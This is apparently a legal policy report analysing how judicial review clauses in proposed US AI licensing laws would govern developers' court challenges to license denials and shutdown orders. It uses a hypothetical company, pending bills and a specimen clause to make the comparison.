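# Judicial review clauses for AI licensing decisions: exclusive courts, deadlines, deference and limits on injunctions

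## How a refused license or a shutdown order reaches a court today

In judicial review, a court examines a government decision and can set it aside if officials broke the law in making it. In the United States, a company that loses before a federal agency can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, the general statute on how agencies act and how people challenge them. Congress often replaces that general route with a special one for a particular subject. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, has surveyed more than 650 statutory provisions on court review of agency rules and orders. A licensing statute for advanced AI would probably add another. Its wording would affect how fast a developer could get a wrongful decision lifted and how long a dangerous system could keep running while the court considered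 the challenge.

The two main kinds of dispute under such a statute would be over license denials and shutdown orders. In a license denial, an agency refuses a developer the permission it needs to train or release an AI system. In a shutdown order, the agency tells a developer to stop training, running or offering a system, often with immediate effect.

As of December 2026, Congress has enacted no AI licensing law, but three pending bills would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up voluntary government testing of the most capable models and disclaimed any authority for mandatory licensing. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) nevertheless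 calls the result involuntary preapproval in practice, citing the withdrawal of an Anthropic model that same month.

A compulsory licensing system would need an act of Congress. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) reviewed eleven sources of existing federal power, including export controls and emergency powers, and concluded that a robust licensing regime would almost certainly require new legislation. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* predicts that courts would quickly stop a permit process that lacked plausible statutory backing.

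### One developer's lawsuit

Suppose Congress passes a licensing statute with no clause on court review. Pellworth, an invented company with its headquarters in Denver and a data center in Texas, runs one licensed model and applies for a permit to train a larger one. In March the licensing office, in Washington, refuses the permit. In May the office decides that the model already running is too good at breaking into computer systems and orders Pellworth to switch it off the same day. Pellworth believes the office misread the test results both times.

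Federal courts can hear only the kinds of cases that Congress has assigned to them, and the APA assigns none, so Pellworth relies on 28 U.S.C. § 1331, which gives the federal district courts (the trial courts) jurisdiction over civil cases arising under federal law. Pellworth also needs the government's consent to the suit. Congress gave that consent in 1976, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) explains, but excluded money damages. If the office was wrong, Pellworth can get its model back but cannot recover the lost revenue under the APA. The APA also gives the right to sue to people aggrieved by "final agency action" who have no other adequate remedy in a court. They have six years to file by default, though a company whose model has been shut down will file within days.

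Pellworth can choose among several courts. The general rule on where to sue the federal government, 28 U.S.C. § 1391(e), lets it file where the agency sits, where Pellworth has its principal place of business, or where a substantial part of the events took place. Those places are Washington, Colorado and, arguably, Texas. Appeals from them go to three different courts of appeals, none of which has to follow the others, so Pellworth's lawyers will look for the one with the most helpful precedents.

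The government will probably question whether each decision was final. A decision is final when the agency has finished deciding and the outcome has legal consequences. Both decisions against Pellworth easily meet this standard. The APA's definition of agency action covers the denial of a license, and the shutdown order exposes the company to penalties if it disobeys. Informal pressure is harder to challenge. In a 2018 case about telemarketing technology, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit), which hears many challenges to federal agencies, held 2–1 that an opinion letter from Federal Trade Commission staff was not final and that courts could not review it under the APA. Sheffner (2018) describes the ruling in *D.C. Circuit Rules FTC Opinion Letter Not “Final Agency Action”*. If the office's staff had only written to Pellworth in April that its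 model seemed to break the rules, the company might well have had to wait for a final decision before suing.

Whether Pellworth can sue under the APA also depends on who signs the order. The Supreme Court does not count the President as an "agency", and an agency's recommendation to the President may not be final action. If the licensing office only advised and the President signed the shutdown order, Pellworth could lose its APA claim even though Congress had written nothing about judicial review. It would then have to bring a constitutional claim, or the rarer kind of suit claiming that an official acted wholly outside the powers Congress gave.

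Pellworth does not have to appeal inside the agency before going to court unless a statute or an agency rule requires it. Under section 704 of the APA, an agency that requires an internal appeal by rule must also suspend its decision while the appeal runs, which an office worried about a dangerous model will not want to do.

The government has 60 days to answer the complaint, so Pellworth immediately asks for a preliminary injunction, a trial court's order forbidding conduct until the court decides the case. The judge weighs Pellworth's chances of winning and its likely harm against the harm to the government and the public, and can rule in weeks, or in days on a temporary restraining order. An injunction against the shutdown order would put the model back in service. Suspending the license denial, however, would still leave Pellworth without the license that the statute requires for training.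 To start the training run lawfully, Pellworth would have to persuade the judge to also forbid the office to enforce the license requirement against it.

The judge normally decides the case itself on the administrative record, the documents the agency had when it decided. There is usually no trial, and Pellworth's engineers cannot introduce a benchmark they ran in June if the office never saw it. The Congressional Research Service divides the judge's work into three inquiries: whether the agency acted lawfully, whether it adequately supported its findings and choices, and whether it followed the required procedure. The judge may not simply replace the office's view of how dangerous the model is with a personal one. But the judge will set the decision aside if the office ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that its own evidence contradicts, and the office's lawyers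 may not defend the decision with reasons they thought of later.

If Pellworth wins, the judge will usually set the decision aside and send the matter back to the office. If the decision was a shutdown order, Pellworth gets nearly everything it wanted, because it can run the model at least until the office writes a better order. If the decision was a permit refusal, Pellworth still has no permit, and the office must decide again and may refuse on better grounds. If the office never answers the application, a court can compel the overdue decision but generally cannot dictate what it should be.

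The losing side then has 60 days to appeal. Either side can appeal a ruling on a preliminary injunction without waiting for the case to end. The court of appeals reviews the same record and decides the same questions, with no duty to defer to the trial judge's answers. The only further appeal is to the Supreme Court, which chooses its cases.

The office can also end the case early by withdrawing the order. If it does so in August, a judge who is satisfied that the office will not resume the conduct may dismiss the suit as moot, meaning that no live dispute remains. The Congressional Research Service notes that some courts of appeals accept such assurances more readily from government than from private defendants. Pellworth would have lost three months and would have no ruling on whether the order was lawful.

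### Moving, narrowing and barring review

Congress can change this route by moving the case to another court, by narrowing what the court may do, or by barring review.

A channeling clause moves review by sending challenges to one court or one procedure and closing the others. Typically the developer files a petition for review, which takes the agency's order to a court of appeals without going through a trial court. The Hobbs Act does this for certain agencies' orders, and other statutes name a single circuit. Pellworth would lose its choice of court and one of its two rounds of argument. That loss is modest in a dispute about test results, because the trial judge would have worked from the agency's documents anyway. Pellworth could still make its arguments and ask the court of appeals for a stay, which would suspend the agency's decision while the case is heard.

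Congress might narrow judicial review without eliminating it by cutting the filing period from years to weeks, telling judges to accept the agency's findings more readily, or forbidding them to suspend an order before final judgment. Pellworth could live with a short deadline because it knows about its orders on the day they arrive. A ban on interim suspensions would hurt it far more.

A preclusion clause bars courts from reviewing some decisions or claims. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA)* gives the example of veterans' benefits, where Congress kept most decisions out of the courts until 1989. Judges strongly presume that Congress wants agencies to answer to courts, and they ask for "clear and convincing evidence" before concluding otherwise. To bar constitutional claims, they require a clear statement from Congress. Courts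 sometimes find implied preclusion even though no clause expressly bars ordinary lawsuits, inferring from a statute's structure and purpose that Congress meant a special review procedure to replace them.

If a drafter wants only a quick answer from one court but writes language broad enough to look like a bar on review, the parties may first have to litigate what the clause means and whether it is constitutional. Pellworth's case would then take longer than under the APA. Delay can also blur the line between narrowing review and barring it. Suppose that Congress forbids interim relief, the court of appeals needs ten months, and Pellworth's competitors overtake its model in eight. Congress has formally only narrowed review, but any judgment the company wins would come too late to be of much use.

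### The case for a special clause, and the case against

Supporters of a special clause worry most about what can happen during the lawsuit. If the shutdown order had applied to a training run two months from completion, the judge might have suspended it in May and upheld it in September. By then the model would exist, and Pellworth or a thief could copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which no judgment could reverse. Representative Ted Lieu sponsored a July 2026 bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies. He defended it as a way to prevent "catastrophic harm", Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

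Judges already have to consider public harm before they grant an injunction, which weakens the argument for taking that power away. Removing it makes sense only if judges are likely to weigh that harm badly. They might, because a judge could have only a few days to absorb technical evidence that the office took weeks to produce. The argument is also much stronger for shutdown orders than for license denials, because suspending a denial would not by itself let the training begin.

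Moving review would produce a final answer sooner. Two courts in succession read the same documents for the same errors, so Congress could remove one of those reviews with little loss. Uniformity is another reason to move review. A developer usually offers a model nationwide, and if the courts of appeals in Texas and Washington interpret the statute's danger threshold differently, the office has to administer two versions of one law until the Supreme Court resolves the conflict.

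In the June executive order, the President told officials to build a classified process for testing what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and a licensing office would probably rely on similar tests. Sending every case to one court limits the number of people who handle the results. Secrecy is a weaker reason to bar judicial review entirely, because federal judges can examine classified evidence in private.

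Opponents object less to moving cases to a different court than to weakening or barring review. One of their concerns is that the government will simply make mistakes. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says that government testers and developers may disagree about how serious a model's vulnerabilities are and how to fix them. It adds that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the bodies responsible for the new tests, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials. Expertise is a main reason judges defer to agencies, so a clause that demands more deference is hard to justify for an agency that has lost many of its experts.

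People on different sides of American politics worry that licensing could be abused for political ends. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that an administration can extract concessions from an AI company that needs government approval to earn revenue, and that safety conditions can turn into restrictions on speech. Secrecy makes such abuse easier, because without published criteria it is hard for an outsider to tell a safety decision from a favor or a punishment. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had not published its present framework for frontier models by mid-October. Much of the pressure would never reach a judge, because a developer that expects slow review, or none, has good reason to give in before there is an order to challenge.

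The last objection concerns the months a company loses to a wrongful order. Because the APA offers no damages, interim relief is the only part of the ordinary suit that protects Pellworth's income while the judges deliberate. A smaller company with a single model on the market may run out of money before it wins, though a very large one can wait for a judgment.

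## What AI licensing bills say about court review

Two Senate bills that would restrict the release of advanced AI contain no clause on court review. A House bill from July 2026 contains a detailed one, but it covers only emergency orders. If a statute doesn't mention review, a developer can still seek ordinary court review under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA).

### Bills with no review clause

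In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024). It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. Developers would have had to test a model for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks and send the office the results before releasing it. The under secretary in charge could have prohibited the release if the developer had not reduced those risks enough. The AGORA database of AI laws and policies lists the bill as defunct in its entry of the same name (2024).

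The bill's only remedies were inside the department. A developer could ask the office for a second review and could appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Each had 90 days to answer, so the two steps could have taken six months. Both were optional, so Pellworth could have gone to court on the day of the prohibition. If the department had made the appeal compulsory by regulation, it would have had to suspend the prohibition while the appeal was pending.

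S. 5616 would have required a developer to test its model and notify the office, but it did not expressly require the developer to wait for approval, so it was not quite a licensing bill. The Secretary could, however, have set timelines by regulation. The heaviest penalty, up to ten years in prison, was for knowingly releasing a model after it had been prohibited. An injunction against the prohibition would therefore have allowed the developer to release the model, whereas suspending a license denial would not, because the developer would still lack a license.

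Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938 in the U.S. Senate, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to join a Department of Energy testing program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that failed to comply could not release its model and would pay at least $1 million per day of violation. The department would report on the risks it found, but the bill gives it no power to block a release because of bad results. As of June 2026, the bill had not moved since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025, according to Legisletter's page of the same name (2025).

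Disputes under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would mostly concern whether a developer had participated in testing. The bill neither defines participation nor sets a deadline for the department to finish testing. Suppose the developer Pellworth submits its model but refuses to provide the weights because it fears a leak. It could wait for the government to seek a fine and defend itself then, but after ten months of refusing, it would risk a fine of at least $300 million. Pellworth would rather sue first under the APA, and the government would probably argue that a request for materials is not a final decision.

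The licensing provisions of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) have no review clause either. Under the bill, the Department of Commerce would license independent verification organizations, which are private assessors that check AI models. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The department would have to revoke an assessor's license if its methods became obsolete or its independence from the industry was compromised. To challenge a revocation, the assessor would have to sue under the APA.

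### Model acts and the proposed superintelligence ban

The Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy group, has written two model acts, complete texts for legislators to adapt. It announced the first in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under that act, developers of the riskier systems would need permits from a new agency. Panels of three officials, chosen at random, would decide each application within 60 days. According to *RTFB*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), a developer that lost could appeal to a board, which could consider the case afresh, and then to the courts.

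Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement is backwards. Criminal courts offer repeated appeals because the worst error there is convicting an innocent person, but he argues that with dangerous AI the worst error is approving a model by mistake, and each appeal gives the company another chance at a mistaken approval. His argument has some force, since a company has no reason to appeal a permit that it should not have received. But the company cannot start training while it appeals a refusal, so the danger arises only if the board or a judge wrongly reverses the panel. The act also partly remedies the imbalance. Jules Robins, a reader whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that a second official in the agency would have standing to contest its head's decisions as too lax.

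The same act would let the President declare an AI emergency for up to a year, or longer with the consent of Congress. During the emergency the government could suspend permits, seize model weights or halt frontier AI work. Mowshowitz describes these as the President's powers, but a passage he quotes leaves some of the judgment to the agency head. This matters because a developer might be able to challenge an order under the APA if the agency head signed it, but not if the President did.

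The Center for AI Policy's second text, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, would base permits on independent private audits and would again include emergency powers, according to its *Model Legislation* (2025). If the agency refused a permit because of a bad audit, an APA suit would have to challenge the agency's reliance on the audit, because the APA does not authorize suits against private auditors.

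In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, defined roughly as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could disempower humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need approval before releasing advanced systems. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

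*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the two sponsors' summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, does not mention courts. Under the proposal, the new department would supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems. Interim relief would matter more here than under any of the other proposals, because Pellworth could restart a model that the government had wrongly switched off, but a judgment in its favor could not restore deleted weights. A developer who disputed that its system was superintelligent would need a court to act before the destruction began.

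### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with four colleagues from both parties. The bill was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if, for example, the model could help someone build a biological weapon and so contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

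The Secretary begins with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and takes effect when the developer receives it. Suppose Pellworth receives one on May 1. Pellworth has ten days to request a hearing inside the department, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must disclose the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. The provisional order expires by June 15 unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

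No court may review or suspend a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on certain constitutional claims. If the Secretary lets the provisional order expire and issues no final order, the courts never decide whether it was justified. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions the exclusive court but not this bar. The bill limits the harm by forbidding a second provisional order against similar activity unless the facts have materially changed. Still, a company with a single model could lose six weeks of revenue without a judge reviewing the order.

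Pellworth can challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court must set a schedule within ten days of the filing. The losing side has 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit, half the usual time. The bill sets no deadline for filing the first suit, though a developer has little reason to wait when an order lapses after 90 days.

The district court may set aside a final order only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance ...", wording taken from the APA. Unusually, the FRONTIER Act applies the same test to a stay. Because the court must "determine" that the order is unlawful, the government would argue that a good chance of winning, which ordinarily counts toward interim relief, is not enough. Pellworth would point to the preceding paragraph of the bill, under which filing a suit does not suspend the order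 "unless the district court orders otherwise". If the government's reading prevailed, the court could grant a stay only when it was ready to decide the whole case.

The bill lets other courts hear claims that section 8 itself, or the structure or authority of the Secretary, violates the Constitution. A developer could bring such a claim even against a provisional order. That wording less clearly covers a claim that the Secretary used a particular order to punish Pellworth for its political speech. Pellworth might have to wait for a final order and then bring that claim in the district court in Washington.

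Disobeying an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation, and willful violators would face up to ten years in prison. In an enforcement action, the court could not reexamine whether a final order was valid.

The bill would give developers more access to court than the APA does in one respect. Section 8 would be the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If an official used another means, the developer could sue in the same district court. Pellworth could use this provision against a presidential order that the APA does not cover, and perhaps against informal pressure that falls short of a final decision.

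That provision could conflict with Representative Lieu's bill on Homeland Security shutdown orders. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill would also allow orders to slow a model down. If Congress passed both bills, a developer facing a Homeland Security order could argue that only the Secretary of Commerce had the power to issue it, unless the second law expressly referred to section 8.

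The table compares the proposals. "APA" means the text has no review clause, so the default rules apply. "Not described" means only that the summaries discussed above omit the term.

| Proposal and status | Decision in dispute | Court | Time to file | Standard | Suspension before judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model act of 2024 (private proposal) | Permit refusals; emergency orders | For permits, the courts after an appeal board; for emergency orders, not described | Not described | Not described | Not described |
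| Model act of 2025 (private proposal) | Permit refusals; emergency orders | Not described | Not described | Not described | Not described |
| S. 5616, 2024 (defunct) | Prohibition on releasing a model | District court (APA) | Six years (APA) | APA | Preliminary injunction |
| S. 2938, 2025 (in Senate committee) | Whether the developer took part in testing; demands for code or weights | District court (APA) | Six years (APA) | APA | Preliminary injunction |
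| FRONTIER Act, 2026 (in House committee): assessor licenses | Refusal or revocation of an assessor's license | District court (APA) | Six years (APA) | APA | Preliminary injunction |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026: emergency orders | Provisional and final orders | District court in Washington, then the D.C. Circuit | No special limit for the suit; 30 days for the appeal | Arbitrary and capricious | Provisional order: none. Final order: only if the court determines that it is unlawful |
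| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 (unveiled in September) | Refusal of approval; destruction of a system | Not described | Not described | Not described | Not described |

### The specimen clause

The FRONTIER Act's review clause covers only emergency orders. A general licensing law would also need to cover license denials, and its drafters might want tighter limits on review. The sample clause below, written for this report, covers both and sets stricter limits than the FRONTIER Act on almost every point.

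> **Judicial review.** In this section, "order" means a license denial or a shutdown order under this Act. (a) The United States Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit has exclusive jurisdiction over every challenge to this Act or to an order, including a constitutional challenge. (b) A person must file a petition for review within 30 days after receiving notice of the order that gives rise to the challenge. (c) The court shall decide the petition on the administrative record. It may set aside an order only if the order is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise contrary to law, or lacks substantial support in that record. (d) No court may stay an order, or forbid its enforcement, before final judgment on the petition. (e) No court may consider the validity of an order in a later civil or criminal case to enforce it. (f) Except as this section provides, no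 court may review an order or any other action under this Act.

Each part is modeled on enacted law, though the wording here is simpler. Part (a) comes from the 2024 law on TikTok, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. The 30-day deadline in part (b) comes from the Communications Act, which gives a company 30 days to appeal when the Federal Communications Commission refuses it a station license. Parts (c) and (f) follow the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Parts (d) and (e) follow the Emergency Price Control Act of 1942.

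Under this clause, Pellworth would have until sometime in April to challenge the license denial it received in March, and until June to challenge the May shutdown order. Both petitions would go directly to the D.C. Circuit. The model would stay off until that court ruled, even if the order looked weak at the start. If Pellworth switched the model back on, it could not defend itself in the enforcement case by proving that the office had misread the tests.

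Part (a) is a channeling clause, while part (f) is a preclusion clause covering everything the office does except license denials and shutdown orders. If the office never answers Pellworth's application, there is no order to petition against under part (a), and part (f), read literally, would also rule out an APA suit to compel a decision.

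## Exclusive review in the D.C. Circuit

Part (a) of the specimen clause would send Pellworth's two petitions for review straight to the D.C. Circuit, and the company would probably ask the court to hear them together. A petition is short. Under the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, it names the parties seeking review, the agency and the order, and the arguments come later in briefs.

### From petition to judgment

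The court must find that there is an order it can review. The clause defines an order as a license denial or a shutdown order, which covers both of Pellworth's cases but leaves others in doubt. Suppose the licensing office grants a license on condition that Pellworth train with half the computing power it asked for. Pellworth would call that a partial denial, but if the court accepted the government's view that it was a grant, part (f) would bar review entirely. It is also unclear whether an order signed only by a division chief is reviewable. The Communications Act, by contrast, requires a company to take a bureau's decision to the full Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before going to court.

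The office has 40 days after it receives the petition to file the administrative record or a list of its contents. Pellworth then has 40 days to file its opening brief, the office has 30 days to respond, and Pellworth has 21 days to reply. These default periods add up to 131 days before oral argument, but the court can change them.

The clerk's office randomly draws three of the court's active and senior judges to hear the case. A separate panel handles urgent motions in the meantime. After argument, the three judges either deny the petition or set the order aside and return the matter to the licensing office.

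The losing side has 45 days to ask for rehearing by the panel or by the full eleven-seat court, which rehears a case only if a majority of its active judges agrees. It has 90 days from the judgment, or from a refusal to rehear, to ask the Supreme Court to take the case. The D.C. Circuit ordinarily withholds its mandate, the document that puts a judgment into effect, until seven days after the deadline for seeking rehearing. Pellworth could therefore win and still have to keep the model off for another 52 days, unless it persuaded the court to issue the mandate early.

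### The TikTok case

Part (a) follows the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. Anyone challenging that law, or an official action under it, could file only in the D.C. Circuit. Challengers had to file within 165 days of enactment to contest the law itself, and within 90 days of an action, finding or determination under the law to contest it. President Biden signed the law on April 24, 2024, so the 165 days ended on October 6. The ban was to start on January 19, 2025, which left the courts at least 105 days to rule.

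TikTok did not wait for the deadline. The table shows the path of its case, *TikTok v. Garland*.

| Date | Step | Days since the petition |
|---|---|---|
| May 7, 2024 | TikTok and ByteDance file a petition for review | 0 |
| May 28, 2024 | The D.C. Circuit sets a fast schedule | 21 |
| September 16, 2024 | Three judges hear argument | 132 |
| December 6, 2024 | The panel upholds the law | 213 |
| December 13, 2024 | The D.C. Circuit refuses to block the law while TikTok goes to the Supreme Court | 220 |
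| December 18, 2024 | The Supreme Court takes the case | 225 |
| January 10, 2025 | The Supreme Court hears argument | 248 |
| January 17, 2025 | The Supreme Court unanimously upholds the law | 255 |

Two courts decided TikTok's case, a major constitutional challenge, in eight and a half months, and nobody had to litigate which court should hear it. A group of TikTok creators filed its own petition a week after the company did, and the D.C. Circuit heard the cases together.

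A contested case in the D.C. Circuit commonly takes about a year. TikTok's case went faster, partly because both sides asked for a ruling by December 6 so that the Supreme Court would have time to act before the ban began. The specimen clause has no such date and does not require the court to expedite review.

Review can take far longer when it starts in a trial court. *Forum Choices for Judicial Review of Federal Agency Rulemaking* (Mead 2025) describes a challenge to a 2015 regulation. The district court dismissed the suit in 2016 because it thought the challengers had not shown a concrete injury and so lacked standing. The D.C. Circuit revived the suit in 2019, the district court upheld the regulation in 2023, and the D.C. Circuit finally ruled on its validity in 2024. This is an extreme case, and a developer whose model had been switched off would have pressed for a quicker ruling.

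Congress also gave TikTok 270 days before its ban began, so the app stayed online while the court reviewed the case. But Pellworth would have to shut off its model on the day of the order, and part (d) forbids a stay. If Pellworth filed in mid-May and its case moved as fast as TikTok's, it would get a judgment in mid-December, after seven months without revenue from its only licensed model.

### Who may file

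A clause that names a single court prevents a tactic that worked in *FDA v. R.J. Reynolds Vapor Co.* (2025). The 2009 tobacco-control law requires a company to get permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new e-cigarette. If the FDA refuses, "any person adversely affected" may petition the D.C. Circuit or the court of appeals for the place where that person lives or has its principal place of business.

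R.J. Reynolds is a North Carolina company, so on its own it could have filed only in the D.C. Circuit or the Fourth Circuit. Both had already ruled for the FDA in similar cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation* (2025). The company instead filed in the Fifth Circuit with a group of retailers, two of them from that circuit. The FDA objected that retailers had no right to petition, but the Supreme Court disagreed, 7–2. Justice Barrett reasoned that a refusal denies retailers the chance to profit from the product and exposes them to prison if they sell it anyway, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Tobacco Product Retailers Can Challenge FDA Marketing Denial* (2025) reports. Justice Jackson, dissenting, called the arrangement an obvious ploy to get around unfavorable rulings, according to Robinson's *Justices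 Side With E-Cigarette Makers in FDA Venue Dispute*.

The tactic would gain Pellworth nothing under part (a), because every petitioner has to go to the same court. The specimen clause still leaves open who may petition, since part (b) refers only to "a person". On Justice Barrett's reasoning, a cloud company that resells Pellworth's model could probably challenge the shutdown order even if Pellworth accepted it. A drafter who wants only developers to sue should write "the applicant" or "the recipient of the order". In *NRC v. Texas*, decided two days before the R.J. Reynolds case, the Court gave a narrower reading to a statute that allows petitions by a "party aggrieved".

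Resellers also complicate the deadline. The ABA Journal reported that, in the e-cigarette case, the government pointed out that the FDA does not notify retailers when it turns a manufacturer down. Part (b) gives a person 30 days from receiving notice, so a reseller that the office never notified could argue that its 30 days had not started.

### Which decisions the clause covers

*EPA v. Calumet Shreveport Refining* (2025) shows that dividing cases among courts by subject can lead to disputes over which court should hear them. The Clean Air Act sends challenges to "nationally applicable" decisions of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to the D.C. Circuit, and challenges to local or regional decisions to the regional courts of appeals. A challenge to a local or regional decision still goes to the D.C. Circuit if the decision rests on a determination of nationwide scope or effect and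 the EPA publishes a finding that it does.

In 2022 the EPA denied many small refineries' requests for exemptions from renewable-fuel requirements, using the same reasoning for all of them. The Fifth Circuit presumed that it was the right court for the refineries in its region, and ruled in their favor. In June 2025, three years after the denials, the Supreme Court vacated that judgment 7–2. It held that each denial was local, but that the cases belonged in the D.C. Circuit because a nationwide determination supplied "a core justification" for the EPA's action, as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Clarifies Framework for Determining Venue in Clean Air Act Litigation* (2025). The two dissenting justices predicted that the new test would produce "protracted and expensive venue litigation", according to Inside EPA's *High Court’s Clean Air Act Venue Test Sows Confusion, Dissenters Say*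 (2025).

Part (a) avoids that dispute because it applies regardless of how far an order reaches. If the statute instead sent orders about a single data center to the nearest court of appeals and orders about models to the D.C. Circuit, the parties would argue about which court should review an order concerning a model running in one data center.

The specimen clause has a different gap. It covers challenges to the Act, license denials and shutdown orders, but not challenges to the office's regulations. If the office issued a regulation setting the danger threshold for every model, Pellworth could not petition against it under part (a), and part (f) would bar a challenge in any other court. Pellworth would have to wait until the office used the regulation to deny it a license, then challenge the regulation in its petition against the denial.

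Other statutes mention only "orders" and leave courts to decide whether the word includes rules. A challenger that misreads the word can lose its case. Mead describes a group that brought a First Amendment challenge to a Securities and Exchange Commission rule in a district court. The D.C. Circuit held that "order" included rules, so the group should have petitioned the court of appeals within 60 days, and it lost its chance to contest the rule before enforcement. Federal law lets a court transfer a case filed in the wrong court and keep the original filing date, but that does not help a challenger who first filed after the deadline.

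ACUS's *Choice of Forum for Judicial Review of Agency Rules* (2024) advises Congress to state which court reviews each kind of action, and to use the word "rules" when it intends a provision to cover them. If part (a) covered "every challenge to this Act, or to a rule or order under it", Pellworth could contest the danger threshold as soon as the office adopted it.

Better wording would not solve every problem, because an agency can act under two statutes at once. A church asked the Justice Department for a religious exemption from the drug laws, and the department refused. The Controlled Substances Act sends challenges to a court of appeals, while claims under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act can start in a district court. The Eleventh Circuit divided over which route applied, and the majority chose the court of appeals. A shutdown order that cited both the AI licensing law and export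 controls would raise the same question. Pellworth could cautiously file in both courts, as Anthropic did in its 2026 dispute with the Department of War, but two lawsuits would use up much of the time that an exclusive court is supposed to save.

### An application the agency never decides

If the office does not act on Pellworth's application, there is no license denial to petition against. Most statutes that send final decisions to a court of appeals do not specify which court hears a complaint about delay, according to ACUS's *Judicial Review of Preliminary Challenges to Agency Action*. The leading opinion on that question is Judge Harry Edwards's in *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), known as TRAC.

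In 1979, consumer groups asked the FCC to decide whether AT&T had earned too much in 1978 and owed its customers refunds. Nearly five years after the public comments came in, the agency still had not decided. The D.C. Circuit held that it could hear the complaint about the delay and that no district court could. It relied on the All Writs Act, which lets a court issue orders that protect its own jurisdiction. By law the court would review the FCC's eventual decision, and the agency could prevent that review by never deciding.

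The opinion also set out six considerations for judging delay:

- The agency's timing must follow a "rule of reason".
- A timetable in the statute can help define what is reasonable.
- Delay is harder to excuse when human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation.
- The court should consider whether speeding up one decision would hold back more important work.
- The court should weigh the harm that the delay causes.
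- A delay can be unreasonable even if the agency acted in good faith.

The court never applied them to the FCC, which had promised to act. It kept the case open instead and told the agency to report on its progress every 60 days.

TRAC gives Pellworth a difficult but possible way to challenge a delay in deciding its application. The specimen clause sends license denials to the D.C. Circuit, so Pellworth could ask that court to step in to protect its power to review a future denial. The government would answer that part (f) bars review of "any other action under this Act", which covers delay because the APA defines agency action to include a failure to act. If the petition survived that objection, the office could still defend the delay by citing a shortage of qualified testers and a need for caution about dangerous models. Pellworth's position would be much stronger if the licensing law set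 a deadline for deciding applications, because the court could then measure the delay against Congress's timetable. Even with a deadline, the office could comply by denying the license.

### Facts the agency never heard

Appellate judges do not take testimony, and in most licensing cases they would not need to, because the test results would already be in the record. That limit becomes a problem when a case depends on something the office never examined. Suppose Pellworth claims that officials shut its model down because its chief executive had criticized the President. Emails that might prove this are unlikely to be in the office's technical files.

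To resolve such a dispute, a court of appeals can send the matter back to the agency for more evidence or appoint a special master, usually an outside lawyer or judge, to hold hearings and recommend findings. Under the Hobbs Act, it can also transfer a case with a genuine factual dispute to a district court. Judges rarely use the last two options. Mead found one case that a court of appeals transferred despite having the power to decide it, and two appellate decisions appointing a master in agency cases, both on petitions brought by the agency.

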